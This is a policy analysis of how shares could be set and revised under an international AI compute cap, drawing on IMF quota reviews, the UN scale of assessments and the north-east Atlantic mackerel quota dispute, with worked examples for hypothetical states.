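By October 2026 the IMF was still exploring a new formula, which could raise Ethiopia's share, according to The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026). The G-24, a group of developing countries, wanted protection for small members. Bessent also called for a new formula, but argued that future reviews should depend on whether the Fund needs more money. Members normally realign shares by distributing new quota, so they would have nothing to distribute if a review found the Fund well funded.

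### What the formula would do at full strength

Colodenco and colleagues calculated what would happen if members applied the 2008 formula strictly to all quotas, old and new. The US voting share would fall to 13.99%, below the roughly 15% needed to block a change. China's would rise from 6.08% to 13.84%, and no single country would have a veto.

The United States would certainly block this outcome, and many poorer countries would have reasons to help. The United States would lose about 2.5 percentage points, only a third of China's gain of almost 8, so other countries would have to lose share too. In the simulation, the poorest countries lose share as a group, and sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and Central Asia are especially vulnerable because their economies have grown slowly. Developing countries as a whole are under-represented, but applying the formula strictly would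 help the fast-growing ones, above all China, partly at the expense of the rest.

There is a good case for moving shares gradually. Small changes are more likely to win 85% of the votes, and they give losing members time to adjust. They also limit the damage if the formula proves flawed, or if a swing in exchange rates temporarily inflates a country's GDP. The IMF also depends on its richer members for loans on top of their quotas. Japan has 6.5% of quotas but provides 18.4% of the Fund's main set of standby credit lines, and it might lend less if its influence fell sharply.

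Developing countries complain that gradual reform has changed little. Rich countries' share of the world economy, measured at PPP, has fallen from 65% in the 1980s to just over 40%, but they still hold 60% of IMF votes. The G-24 said in 2024 that this undermines the Fund's "legitimacy and credibility". Paulo Nogueira Batista, formerly Brazil's executive director at the IMF, explained the deadlock by saying that "veto power is used to protect veto power", as quoted by Colodenco and colleagues. In September 2026, finance chiefs of the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, again called for a stronger voice, according to Reuters' *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026).

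The record seems to support the complaint. The 14th review raised China's vote by a little over two percentage points. At that pace, closing the gap to 13.84% would take four more reviews, or about twenty years if members finished each one on time and put it into force at once. Members have completed one review of that size since 2000. A rule against excessive change in a single review would be reasonable if reviews regularly changed shares, but combined with an American veto and slow ratification, it could keep shares near their present level for decades.

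### Realignment through growth

The IMF usually leaves existing quotas alone and distributes only new ones. This method would appeal to the parties to a compute treaty because none of them would have to give up chips. Suppose States A, B and C raise their combined cap from 10 million to 15 million H100-equivalents some years after signing. By then, a formula gives target shares of 45% for A, 25% for B and 30% for C. The parties divide the 5 million of new quota in those proportions, so A receives 2.25 million, B 1.25 million and C 1.5 million.

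| | At signing (cap 10 million) | Equal 50% increase (cap 15 million) | New quota follows the target (cap 15 million) | All quota follows the target (cap 15 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 6.00 million (60%) | 9.00 million (60%) | 8.25 million (55%) | 6.75 million (45%) |
| State B | 2.50 million (25%) | 3.75 million (25%) | 3.75 million (25%) | 3.75 million (25%) |
| State C | 1.50 million (15%) | 2.25 million (15%) | 3.00 million (20%) | 4.50 million (30%) |

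C's quota doubles, but its share reaches only 20%. A still has 55%, ten points above its target. A 50% rise in the cap closes a third of each gap because new quota makes up a third of the new total. The parties would have to double the cap to close half of each gap, and raise it to ten times its original level to close 90%.

Repeated increases would move C's share toward its target slowly. If the parties raised the cap by 50% at every five-year review and the target stayed the same, C would have 27% after four reviews, and the cap would be just over 50 million, five times its original level.

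The parties could reach the target faster by giving A none of the new quota. A's 6 million would be 45% of a cap of 13.3 million, so an increase of a third would be enough if B received 0.83 million of it and C 2.5 million. No state would lose any chips, but A would have to vote for an increase that gave it nothing, when an equal increase to the same cap would give it another 2 million. The table shows the same problem at a cap of 15 million, where full realignment would leave A with more compute than at signing but 2.25 million less than under an equal increase.

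The larger difficulty is that raising a compute cap to make room for C would weaken the limit, whereas the IMF can raise its total whenever its members want to lend more, and a bigger pool of money is not dangerous in itself. As algorithms improve, safety might even require a flat or falling cap, which would leave no new quota to hand out.

With the cap fixed at 10 million H100-equivalents, C could reach 30% only by gaining 1.5 million, all of it from A, whose quota would drop from 6 million to 4.5 million. Under the IMF's consent rule, A could refuse. That rule protects only the size of each quota, so shares can move while the total is growing. When the total is fixed, a member that keeps all its quota also keeps its share, so no member's share could fall without its consent.

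A falling cap would make the loss larger. If the parties cut the total to 8 million and applied the target shares, A would lose 2.4 million, B would lose 0.5 million and C would gain 0.9 million. They could reduce these losses by exempting C from the cut and making A and B absorb all of it. C would then keep its 1.5 million, and its share would rise to almost 19%. To raise C's share to 30% this way, they would have to halve the original cap to 5 million, and A would have to give up more than 60% of its compute.

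## The UN scale of assessments: shares recalculated by formula every three years

Every three years the UN General Assembly adopts a scale of assessments, which sets the percentage of the UN's regular budget that each of the 193 members must pay. The UN applies its formula in full, and the calculation does not use members' previous percentages. Shares have therefore moved much further than at the IMF, where members calculate shares by formula but then mostly leave the old ones alone. UN shares still lag several years behind the economies on which they are based.

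### Who calculates and who decides

The regular budget pays for the UN's day-to-day running and came to $3.45 billion for 2026 (UN News, *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026*, 2025). Member states split the separate peacekeeping budget using a modified version of the scale.

The Committee on Contributions, a technical body with 18 members, does the calculations. It meets for three or four weeks, usually in June, and advises the Assembly on how to divide the costs "broadly according to capacity to pay", as the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions* puts it. The Assembly, where no member has a veto, then decides.

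The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), the resolution for 2025–2027, lists the elements of the formula and then every member's rate. For all the large contributors, these rates are the same ones the committee calculated in June. Governments negotiate the formula, which then determines the rates.

The Assembly has also kept to its timetable. Since 2000 it has adopted nine scales, one every third year, each between 22 and 24 December, about a week before the old one expired. It is probably punctual partly because the UN needs a valid scale to bill its members in January. National legislatures don't have to ratify the new rates, so none can delay them as the US Congress delayed the IMF's 14th review, although a legislature can still refuse to pay.

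### From national income to a bill

The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) shows how each step of the formula changes each member's rate. Australia and Bangladesh illustrate most of the steps, and the United States and China illustrate the rest.

| Rate after each step (%) | Australia | Bangladesh | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world income | 1.621 | 0.460 | 24.976 | 18.448 |
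| Debt relief | 1.641 | 0.455 | 25.283 | 18.354 |
| Low-income adjustment | 1.940 | 0.169 | 25.283 | 19.319 |
| Floor of 0.001% | 1.940 | 0.168 | 25.283 | 19.316 |
| Ceiling of 0.01% for least developed countries | 1.946 | 0.010 | 25.283 | 19.374 |
| Ceiling of 22% | 2.040 | 0.010 | 22.000 | 20.004 |

The UN's statisticians start with each country's gross national income (GNI), the total income of its residents, which they convert to dollars, normally at market exchange rates. For countries below the World Bank's high-income line, they subtract 12.5% of the country's foreign debt from each year's income, on the assumption that it repays the debt over eight years. Australia is too rich to qualify for this deduction, so its share of the total income left after these deductions rises slightly.

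The low-income adjustment has a much larger effect. A country qualifies if its income per head is below the world average, and its discount is:

Discount = 80% × (world average − country's income per head) / world average

Bangladesh's income per head is about $2,500, nearly 79% below the world average of about $11,700. The UN multiplies this gap by 80%, which it calls the gradient, to get a discount of about 63%. Countries above the average cover the cost of all such discounts, which raises Australia's rate by 18%. The United States does not share this cost, because the ceiling will limit its rate anyway.

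The last three steps are limits. The floor sets a minimum payment, which was $31,509 in 2024. The ceiling for the least developed countries, a UN category of very poor states, cuts Bangladesh's rate by another 94%, to one forty-sixth of its share of world income. The 22% ceiling benefits only the United States, and the other members pay the 3.283 percentage points it saves. This raises Australia's rate to 2.040%, about 26% more than its share of world income.

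The statisticians run the whole calculation twice, once with average incomes for the latest three years of data and once with those for the latest six, and average the two results. The table shows the averaged results.

### The same method since 2001

The Assembly has used this method for every scale since 2001–2003, and shares have changed greatly. China's rate rose from 2.053% in 2004–2006 to 5.148% in 2013–2015, and then to 7.921%, 12.005%, 15.254% and 20.004% in the four scales through 2025–2027. Japan's rate fell from 19.468% in 2004–2006 to 6.930% in 2025–2027. China's latest increase, 4.75 percentage points, is about twice what it gained in the IMF's 14th review.

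Economic growth explains only part of that increase. China's share of world income rose by 10.6% between the last two scales, but its assessment rate rose by 31.1%. In the three-year calculation, its income per head had passed the world average, so it lost its discount and began paying for other countries' discounts. In the six-year calculation, its income per head was still just below the average. Averaged over both, its income per head was $11,683, compared with a world average of $11,685.

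Russia crossed the same line, so its rate rose by 12.2% even though its share of world income fell slightly. These jumps would be smaller if all members shared the cost of the discounts, as they did before 1979. But countries just below the average could then pay more in surcharges than they received in relief, which is why the UN changed the rule. A compute treaty would pose the same choice if it gave poorer states a bonus that stopped at a fixed income.

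### Politics in the parameters

Because the shares are tied to a formula, members argue about its settings. The ceiling on any member's share fell from 39.89% in 1946 to 25%, and the Assembly then cut it to 22% for the 2001 scale. It has stayed there since, so the largest contributor's share has not changed in nine scales. Without the ceiling, the United States would have paid 30.5% of the budget in 2007–2009 and 22.8% in 2016–2018, and would pay 25.3% now. At the 2026 budget, the current difference is more than $100 million a year.

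Members chose the other settings in much the same way. The low-income gradient was 40% in 1948 and reached 85% in 1983 before settling at 80%. Base periods, the years whose data determine the shares, have ranged from one year to ten. The present combination of three and six years is a compromise between members who wanted shorter periods and those who wanted longer ones. The UN's Statistics Division told the committee that the base period affects the results more than any other element, and that no choice of period is technically better than another.

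The UN scales from 1986 to 1998 also included a "scheme of limits", which restricted large increases and decreases in a member's rate from one scale to the next. The scheme proved complicated and created distortions of its own, so the Assembly phased it out over two scales, and its effects were gone by 2001. The committee still opposes any such scheme, whereas IMF members want to avoid excessive change in any one review.

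A hypothetical case shows how the distortions arise. Suppose States A, B and C have shares of 60%, 25% and 15%, a formula now gives 50%, 25% and 25%, and no share may rise by more than a fifth at one revision. C can rise only to 18%, so the other seven points must go to A and B. If they divide these in proportion to their formula shares, A gets 54.7% and B gets 27.3%. B's share rises although nothing about B has changed. C would reach 25% only at the third revision, six years late on a three-year cycle, and would take longer to catch up with the formula if its economy kept growing.

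The UN's experience does not rule out limits on change for compute. A member whose UN rate jumps has to pay more, but a state whose quota falls sharply might have to switch off data centres. Limiting only the cuts, for example to 10% of a quota at a time, and delaying the matching increases would be simpler. That would still slow C's rise, but at least for a reason the parties could defend.

### How far the shares trail the economy

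The rates for 2025–2027 come from incomes in 2017–2022. The six-year average centres on the start of 2020 and the three-year average on the middle of 2021, so together they describe the world about three quarters of the way through 2020. The midpoint of the period in which the rates apply is the middle of 2026:

2026.5 − (2020.0 + 2021.5) / 2 = 5.75 years

If a treaty copied the UN's timetable and State C's true share of the three economies rose by two percentage points a year, C's quota would trail its true share by an average of 11.5 points. The gap would grow from 8.5 points on the day a new table took effect to 14.5 on the day it expired. Under a cap of 10 million H100-equivalents, the average gap would be 1.15 million, more than three quarters of C's quota at signing.

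The delay has three causes. Averaging over past years adds 2.25 years, the wait between the last year of data and the start of the new scale adds 2, and keeping the rates fixed for three years adds 1.5. Parties to a compute treaty could shorten all three.

| Design | Average age of the data | C's average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| UN method | 5.75 years | 11.5 points |
| UN method, recalculated every year | 4.75 years | 9.5 points |
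| Recalculated every year, three-year average only | 4 years | 8 points |
| Recalculated every year, latest year only | 3 years | 6 points |

Members have discussed annual recalculation since 1997. Supporters argue that it would help countries hit by wars or disasters, and that several small changes are easier to absorb than one large one. Many members oppose it because rates would be less predictable for national budgets and the Assembly would have to approve a new scale every year. It would also take only one year off the delay.

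Newer data are also less reliable. For the 2025–2027 scale, the Statistics Division had to estimate the 2022 income of 36 members, compared with 17 for 2021 and 4 for 2017. Governments often revise their first estimates. Libya's rate more than doubled, from 0.018% to 0.040%, after the country submitted revised data, although its economy had shrunk by an average of 5.5% a year between 2017 and 2022.

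The delay also protects incumbents. A state whose share is shrinking keeps its higher share for several years, as if the treaty had grandfathered part of it, and can anticipate the cut long before it takes effect. State A might accept a formula with a long delay when it would reject a quick one, but the delay would hurt C.

### The next scale

The Assembly must adopt the scale for 2028–2030 by the end of 2027. It has asked the committee to review the method and report by the main part of the Assembly's 82nd session, which begins that autumn. The method seems unlikely to change much. At its June 2025 session, according to the United Nations summary, the committee again rejected any scheme of limits and left annual recalculation, sudden jumps in rates and other proposals for further study.

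Critics of the low-income adjustment say it helps too many countries. Of the 133 that receive it in the six-year calculation, 106 are middle-income countries by the World Bank's definition. If only countries the Bank classes as low-income qualified, the adjustment would move about 0.13 percentage points of the budget instead of 8.5. Defenders reply that the relief shrinks automatically as countries grow, and that any change should improve the method rather than just cut the bills of those above the threshold.

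Some members also want a "safeguard" to keep rates close to income shares, because most countries above the threshold now pay about 30% more than their income share. With a cap of 20% above the income share, Australia would pay at most 1.945%. Opponents say such a cap would cancel much of the relief for poorer countries, and some of them proposed a cap for developing countries instead.

A formula can itself go out of date, as in the case of debt relief. In 1986 the UN assumed that countries repaid their debts over eight years because it lacked data on actual repayments. It now has those data for 121 countries, and the average repayment period is about 9.5 years. Members still disagree about whether to use the data, partly because the choice affects how much relief each country gets. The method has lasted partly because of this deadlock. As at the IMF, the existing arrangement continues until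 members agree on a better one, but the UN's arrangement includes recalculating every member's share.

Parties to a compute treaty could not safely leave their formula unchanged for 25 years. They could set it to expire later than the quota table, so that most revisions would only recalculate quotas with the existing formula and the parties would need to negotiate only occasionally.

### Rates that members do not pay

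A formula can set what each member owes, but it does not ensure payment. Members ended 2025 owing a record $1.6 billion, according to the Indian news site Onmanorama (2026). *India flags UN financial crisis as budget arrears hit $1.46 billion* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that by October 2026 members owed $1.46 billion on the regular budget and $4.1 billion on peacekeeping. The Secretary-General has blamed years of shortfalls on late or missing payments, particularly by the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform*.

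The UN's own rules made matters worse by requiring it to credit unspent money to its members at the end of each budget period, even if it had never received the money and the member was in arrears. In June 2026 the Assembly agreed to a four-year trial under which the UN returns unspent funds only if it has the cash. Without the change, it would have had to give back $420 million in January 2027, about 13% of the year's regular budget. The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the decision "prevents a (boat) sinking" but does not solve the underlying problem, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026).

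The main penalty for not paying is weak. A member loses its vote in the Assembly once its arrears equal or exceed its contributions for the previous two full years, so a large contributor can owe more than a year's dues and still vote. The Assembly can make exceptions for members that are unable to pay because of circumstances beyond their control. In 2024 the committee recommended exceptions for Comoros, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Somalia.

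Under a compute treaty, holding more chips than the quota allows would be the equivalent of arrears. The UN can see at once that a payment has not arrived, but inspectors would have to find the extra chips. When a revision lowered its share, a state that had kept to its old quota could break the treaty just by failing to switch off chips. The treaty would need a timetable for these reductions and a penalty that applied well before two years had passed.

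### A burden and an entitlement

UN members gain from looking small and poor because the scale divides a bill, but states would gain from looking large under a compute quota, which is a permission. The UN's adjustments therefore cannot carry over unchanged. If the parties used UN rates to divide a cap of 10 million H100-equivalents, Bangladesh would get 1,000, compared with 46,000 based on its share of world income, because the relief that lowers poor countries' dues would also lower their quotas. The 22% ceiling, which reduces what the United States pays the UN, would limit it to 2.2 million H100-equivalents, while grandfathering would give it about 7.2 million, so American negotiators would want a floor under their quota instead.

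Arguments over data would change direction too. In 2024 one member of the UN committee asked it to use Russia's latest census, which counts the population of Crimea. A larger population would lower Russia's income per head, which had just crossed the threshold for the low-income adjustment. The other members did not support the proposal, which also covered disputed territories elsewhere, and too few were present to hold a vote. Under a compute formula based on population, a state could claim disputed territory to get a larger quota. Governments would also be tempted to overstate growth or choose an exchange rate that raises their reported income, whereas the UN has to watch for understated income.

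Existing statistics are partly protected against this because governments use them for several purposes. A country that understated its income to lower its UN bill would also weaken its claim to a larger IMF quota. A compute treaty could create a similar tension by charging each state for inspections in proportion to its quota. But the inspection bill would probably be small compared with the value of the compute, so it would discourage only minor exaggeration, and the parties would still need to check one another's figures.

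The difference matters most for whether states would accept a formula at all. When China's economy grows faster than Japan's, the UN formula raises China's bill and cuts Japan's, so the older economic powers have good reason to accept it. The United States has little reason to oppose it, since the ceiling keeps the US rate at 22%. China can afford its larger bill. It had paid its full 2026 share of over $641 million by early September, according to *聯合國秘書長辦公室：中國已繳納聯合國常規預算會費* (2026), a report from the Chinese-language service of the Russian news agency Sputnik.

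If the same formula set compute quotas, the states that held the most chips would have to give some up, and a growing rival would gain the right to own that many more. The stakes would also be much higher. China's 4.75-point increase costs it roughly $150 million a year, while a shift of that size under a cap of 10 million H100-equivalents would move 475,000 of them, almost a third of State C's original quota. State A might still agree to a formula at signing, when it could bargain for a slow one or a guaranteed minimum share. Once the formula began to cut its quota, State A would have a motive to change the parameters, and no major contributor to the UN has had such a motive since 2001.

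## Fish catch quotas: yearly totals, old shares and moving stocks

Governments that share a fish stock usually change the total catch every year but keep each country's share fixed for decades. This works well while the fish stay in the same waters. In the north-east Atlantic, a mackerel stock spread into the waters of countries with little or no share of it, and since 2010 no agreement has covered all the countries that fish it.

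### A new total every year

The total allowable catch (TAC) is the tonnage that all boats may take from a stock in a year. In the north-east Atlantic, governments base it on advice from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body. Scientists collect data in ports, on fishing vessels and on research surveys, then estimate the size of the stock and calculate a safe catch. In June 2025, ICES published advice on 48 stocks at once, the work of hundreds of scientists (ICES, 2025). Governments then set the total and multiply it by each share to get the quotas.

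Once the parties have settled the shares, they all gain or lose in proportion when the total changes, so the yearly talks are mostly about how much risk to take with the stock. In October 2026, EU ministers raised the 2027 limits for Baltic herring and sprat and kept the recovery measures for cod (Strong 2026, *EU agrees higher Baltic Sea fishing limits*). The same month, Norway and Russia agreed on higher cod and haddock quotas for the Barents Sea despite continuing conflicts over access to fishing grounds and ports (Nilsen 2026, *Norway and Russia agree to increase cod and haddock quotas*). The two countries have split these stocks equally since the 1970s, after setting some aside for others, so they had only the total to discuss.

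Governments do not have to follow the advice. ICES recommended zero catch of North Sea cod for 2026, but the EU, the UK and Norway agreed on 14,034 tonnes, according to CMS's *North Sea cod quota negotiations ignore scientific advice for zero catch* (2025).

A catch total is even weaker when it isn't divided into shares. The commission that manages Atlantic tuna has a TAC for yellowfin, but its members have not been able to agree on how to divide it. They failed again in November 2026, after 12 years of catches above the total, according to *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation* (Bylett, 2026). Without national quotas, it is hard to hold any one country responsible for the excess.

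### The EU's keys from the 1970s

The EU divides its catch by a principle called relative stability. In 1983 member states fixed each country's percentage of each stock, based mainly on catches between 1973 and 1978. They adjusted the shares for countries that had lost distant fishing grounds when coastal states extended their zones to 200 nautical miles, and for regions that depended heavily on fishing. The second adjustment, known as the Hague Preferences, can still raise Ireland's quota when a stock's total falls very low. The Irish fisheries agency BIM estimated in *ICES advice* that, without the preferences, following the scientific advice for 2026 would cut Ireland's mackerel quota from 39,914 tonnes to 10,907.

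Member states have several reasons to keep the old percentages. Ministers already negotiate late into the night over totals, and if the percentages changed, some would have to explain a loss at home. Fleet owners have some idea of what their boats will be allowed to catch when they borrow against them. Countries can also swap quotas, which corrects some of the mismatches. Perhaps most important, the base period ended before the agreement began, so no country can raise its share by fishing more.

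But the keys reflect the fisheries of fifty years ago. Few boats caught hake in the North Sea in the 1970s, for instance, so the keys allot little of it there. Hake has since become much more common in those waters, and crews fishing for other species can haul up hake that their country has no quota to cover.

### Tonnes or percentages

New Zealand introduced tradable catch quotas in 1986 and defined them in tonnes. A company with a quota of 1,000 tonnes had the right to land that much every year, whatever happened to the stock. To lower the total catch, the government had to buy quota back. Scientists soon concluded that stocks of orange roughy, a slow-growing deep-water fish, could support much smaller catches than they had thought. Buying out the excess would have been very expensive, so in 1990 the government converted the quotas into percentages of the total.

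Since then, a cut in the total has automatically reduced every holder's tonnage. Taxpayers used to bear the risk that a stock would shrink. Holders now bear that risk, but they also gain without paying when the stock grows.

A compute treaty would face the same choice. Suppose States A, B and C have quotas of 6 million, 2.5 million and 1.5 million H100-equivalents and then decide that the cap should fall from 10 million to 8 million. If the treaty guarantees the numbers, the quotas still add up to 10 million, and each state can refuse a cut or demand payment for accepting one. If the treaty guarantees percentages instead, the quotas become 4.8 million, 2 million and 1.2 million as soon as the parties lower the cap. The IMF's consent rule resembles New Zealand's original system because it protects the size of a member's quota. Percentages suit a compute cap better because safety may require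 lowering it.

### How the mackerel agreement broke down

From 1999 the EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands shared most of the mackerel among themselves. Between 2000 and 2008 the totals they set were never more than 8% above ICES's advice. Boats often caught more, though, partly because the totals left out some fishing in international waters.

Around 2006 the mackerel stock spread north-west as the sea warmed. Mackerel prefer water between 6 and 15 °C, and the seas around Iceland became a summer feeding ground. Icelandic boats caught 363 tonnes in 2005, 36,706 in 2007 and 112,286 in 2008, according to estimates in ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025). By 2008 Iceland was taking almost 18% of the total catch.

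Iceland had asked since 1999 to be recognised as a coastal state, which would have given it a seat in the quota talks, but Norway and the EU refused until 2010. Under the law of the sea, a state controls fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast, so Iceland set its own quota without their agreement. In their annual talks, the other parties had allotted Iceland less than 2,000 tonnes, or about 0.31% of the total (Østhagen, Spijkers and Totland, 2020, *Collapse of cooperation?*).

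The parties could not agree on what the fish's movement meant. Negotiators often base claims on zonal attachment, which is how much of a stock lives in each country's waters and for how long. Norway put Iceland's at about 5%, while Iceland claimed 16% in 2012. It also pointed out that the fish increased their weight by around half while feeding in its waters. Each side explained the movement in a way that supported its claim. Norway and the EU regarded it as a temporary irregularity, while Iceland saw it as part of a lasting change in the climate.

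The dispute then spread to the Faroe Islands, which were already in the agreement. They had about 5% of the total and asked to renegotiate once Iceland was fishing on such a scale, but Norway and the EU refused, according to Totland, writing separately in Norwegian. The Faroese set their own quota too, and their catch rose from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011. Joint management collapsed in 2010. In January 2013 the EU and Norway said, in a document the Norwegian Government published, that the "new and unilateral fisheries" directly threatened sustainable management. Later that year the EU banned imports of Faroese mackerel and herring. It lifted the ban in August 2014, after the Faroese challenged it at the World Trade Organization.

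By then the EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands had a new deal. It set a total catch of 1.24 million tonnes for 2014, 23% above the top of ICES's advised range, and gave the Faroes 12.6%, according to the Government of the Faroe Islands' *Mackerel agreement should herald new era of fisheries cooperation* (2014). The Faroes had more than doubled their share by setting their own quota. The three parties set aside 15.6%, or about 193,000 tonnes, for everyone else, mainly with Iceland in mind, but Iceland, Russia and Greenland together caught 368,000 tonnes that year. Iceland called in the other parties' envoys to protest that the deal exceeded the scientific advice, according to its Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Serious concerns regarding how agreement on mackerel was reached* (2014), although its own catch that year was its largest ever.

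The deal was due to run until 2018, but the parties extended it by two years. It lapsed at the end of 2020, as the UK left the EU's fisheries policy and became a separate party. Norway and the Faroe Islands, both members of the deal, then acted much as Iceland had. Norway's catch rose from 211,672 tonnes in 2020 to 294,086 in 2022, and the Faroese catch rose from 69,064 tonnes in 2020 to 175,832 in 2023.

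Østhagen and colleagues drew on earlier interviews with 26 politicians, officials, scientists and people in the industry to explain why the agreement failed to adapt. Fishing companies have great influence over the negotiating positions of Iceland and the Faroes, and considerable influence over Norway's. All decisions require consensus, and each government expected to do better by holding out. The researchers doubted that a sunset clause would help, because the parties would bring the same claims to the new talks, and the lapse in 2020 supports their doubts.

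### Quotas that add up to more than the total

Each country that sets its own quota can claim to be taking a reasonable share of a sensible total, but the shares add up to more than 100%. In the invented example, if A and B kept their 60% and 25% while C gave itself 30%, the three would hold 11.5 million H100-equivalents under a cap of 10 million.

The mackerel quotas exceeded the advice in every year from 2010 to 2025. The excess in the table is calculated from ICES's figures, using the top of any advised range.

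| Year | ICES advice (thousand tonnes) | Sum of declared quotas (thousand tonnes) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 572 | 885 | 55% |
| 2011 | 672 | 959 | 43% |
| 2012 | 639 | 927 | 45% |
| 2013 | 542 | 906 | 67% |
| 2014 | 1,011 | 1,392 | 38% |
| 2015 | 906 | 1,229 | 36% |
| 2016 | 774 | 1,057 | 37% |
| 2017 | 857 | 1,173 | 37% |
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 81% |
| 2019 | 770 | 864 | 12% |
| 2020 | 922 | 1,091 | 18% |
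| 2021 | 852 | 1,199 | 41% |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 49% |
| 2023 | 782 | 1,188 | 52% |
| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 34% |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 32% |

The quotas include some unused tonnage that countries carried over from earlier years. Actual catches have averaged 39% above the advice since 2010.

The low figure for 2019 is due in large part to a revised stock assessment. ICES first advised a catch of 318,403 tonnes for that year, then reassessed the stock and raised its advice to 770,358 tonnes. Such large corrections weaken the advice, because a government that dislikes a low number can hope the next one will be higher.

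Buyers have also applied pressure, but losing a sustainable seafood label has not been enough to produce an agreement among all the parties. In March 2012, after two years of catches above the advice, certifiers suspended seven mackerel fisheries from the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) label. MSC's *Mackerel certificates suspended by Certifiers* (2012) attributes the problem to countries outside the certified fleets and the breakdown of international talks. The certified boats therefore lost the label because of other countries' catches, and their owners could do little except lobby. The fisheries later regained their certificates, but in 2019 certifiers suspended every north-east Atlantic mackerel fishery, this time including Iceland's and the Faroes'. The MSC explained that the stock had fallen below a precautionary level and quotas exceeded the advice. In April 2026 the Marine Conservation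 Society, a British charity, advised shoppers to avoid the fish, according to FiskerForum (2026).

### The deal of December 2025

In September 2025 ICES estimated that the stock had fallen below the level at which it may struggle to reproduce, and advised a 70% cut, to 174,357 tonnes for 2026. Saving Seafood (2025) reported that members of the regional fisheries commission opposed a total in line with that advice at a meeting in November. In December the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed among themselves on a total of 299,010 tonnes, 72% above the advice.

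That number also comes from ICES, which had published it as one of several alternative scenarios. Under the official advice, the stock had a 50% chance of still being below the critical level in 2027. With a catch of 299,010 tonnes, the chance was 57%, and with no fishing it was 39%. The four governments took a greater risk than ICES recommended, though the difference in risk is much smaller than the difference in tonnage.

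The UK Government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) sets out the new shares. The net shares include quota that the four countries transfer to one another in return for access to waters and other concessions. Shares under the 2014 deal are calculated from 2015 tonnages published by ICSF, a group that supports fishworkers.

| | Before the dispute | 2014 deal | 2025 deal | 2025 deal, net |
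|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faroe Islands | about 5% | 12.6% | 13.35% | 12.00% |
| Iceland | 0.31% allotted | Not a party | 12.50% | 10.50% |
| Norway | – | 22.5% | 28.24% | 26.40% |
| UK | Part of the EU | Part of the EU | 25.36% | 30.55% |
| EU | – | 49.3%, including the UK | Not a party | Not a party |
| Left for others | – | 15.6% | 20.55% | 20.55% |

Iceland's share is now forty times the one it rejected. Norway, which had objected most strongly to Iceland's claim, has also gained. The 20.55% left for the EU, Greenland and Russia comes to about 61,000 tonnes, less than the 67,548 tonnes Russia alone claimed for 2026. Those three took almost 29% of the catch in 2024.

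In a statement that EU Reporter reprinted, the European Commission complained that the four countries had signed the deal without consulting it. FiskerForum quoted Tim Heddema, vice-president of the EU fishing industry group Europêche, as saying the deal rewarded countries for setting "excessive and inflated quotas". The table largely supports his claim. The EU had at first followed the scientific advice, but by July 2026 it had accepted the four countries' total, according to Inside Climate News' *Europe Opens a New Front in the Mackerel Wars*.

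The Scottish Government's *UK, Norway, Faroe Islands and Iceland reach mackerel arrangement* (2025) estimates that the deal limits the coastal states' combined claims to around 107.5% of the total, compared with almost 118% without it. The deal applies through 2028 and then continues until a party gives 12 months' notice. A side agreement between the UK and Norway applies only while neither country changes its share, according to the Scottish Government's *Mackerel UK and Norway*. Either country would therefore lose the side agreement's benefits if it raised its claim.

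The coastal states have been tougher on Russia, which is not one of them and fishes for mackerel in international waters. Since 28 August 2026, the regional commission has capped Russia's catch there at 1,495 tonnes. Boats from other members may not refuel Russian vessels carrying more than that or take fish from them at sea, as The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026) reports. The Commission says Russia has increased its claimed share fivefold. But according to ICES's figures, Russian boats have taken 7% to 15% of the catch every year since 2010, so the new limit of 0.5% would remove a long-standing fishery.

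In September 2026 ICES raised its advice for 2027 by 102%, to 352,938 tonnes. In *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, puts the stock only just above the critical level and explains that crossing this line has a large effect on the advice. Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish industry group, therefore goes too far when he says the recovery vindicated the four countries' choice of total for 2026 (quoted in Strong, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*, 2026). The new figure is also 11% below current catches, according to *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11% dans l'Atlantique* (Le Courrier du Vietnam, 2026). That implies boats are taking nearly 400,000 tonnes in 2026, more than twice what ICES advised for that year. No agreement on shares yet covers every country fishing the stock.

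### Britain and the EU

The UK was in a position somewhat like Iceland's when it left the EU. EU boats caught many of their fish in British waters, and British negotiators wanted shares based on zonal attachment, while the EU wanted to keep the old keys. Under their 2020 trade agreement, the EU gave up quota worth 25% of the value of its catch in UK waters, more than half in the first year and the rest in steps to 2026. The agreement sets the UK's share of mackerel at 27.8343% from 2026 onwards.

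EU boats had access to British waters until 30 June 2026, after which it would have depended on yearly talks. In May 2025 the EU and UK extended this access to 30 June 2038. Unlike access, the shares have no expiry date. If the two sides cannot agree on the yearly totals by 20 December, the agreement requires them to provisionally use the scientific advice for most stocks.

The UK got less than it wanted because it also needed things from the EU, mainly a market for its fish and a wider trade deal. The phased transfer gave EU fleets time to shrink. In the revision after ten years, State A gives up 0.78 million H100-equivalents. Spread over five and a half years, the loss would be about 140,000 a year, and State A could cover much of that by not replacing old chips.

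### Shares that follow the fish

Disputes like the one over mackerel will probably become more common. In a 2022 paper in *Global Change Biology*, Palacios-Abrantes and colleagues modelled how 9,132 stocks shared by neighbouring countries would move under high greenhouse gas emissions. They projected that 23% would have shifted by 2030 and 45% by the end of the century. Pinsky and colleagues projected the ranges of 892 species in a 2018 paper in *Science* and found that 70 or more countries would probably gain new shared stocks by 2100 if emissions stayed high. Both studies model where fish can live, so they show how many agreements will come under strain but don't estimate how many will fail.

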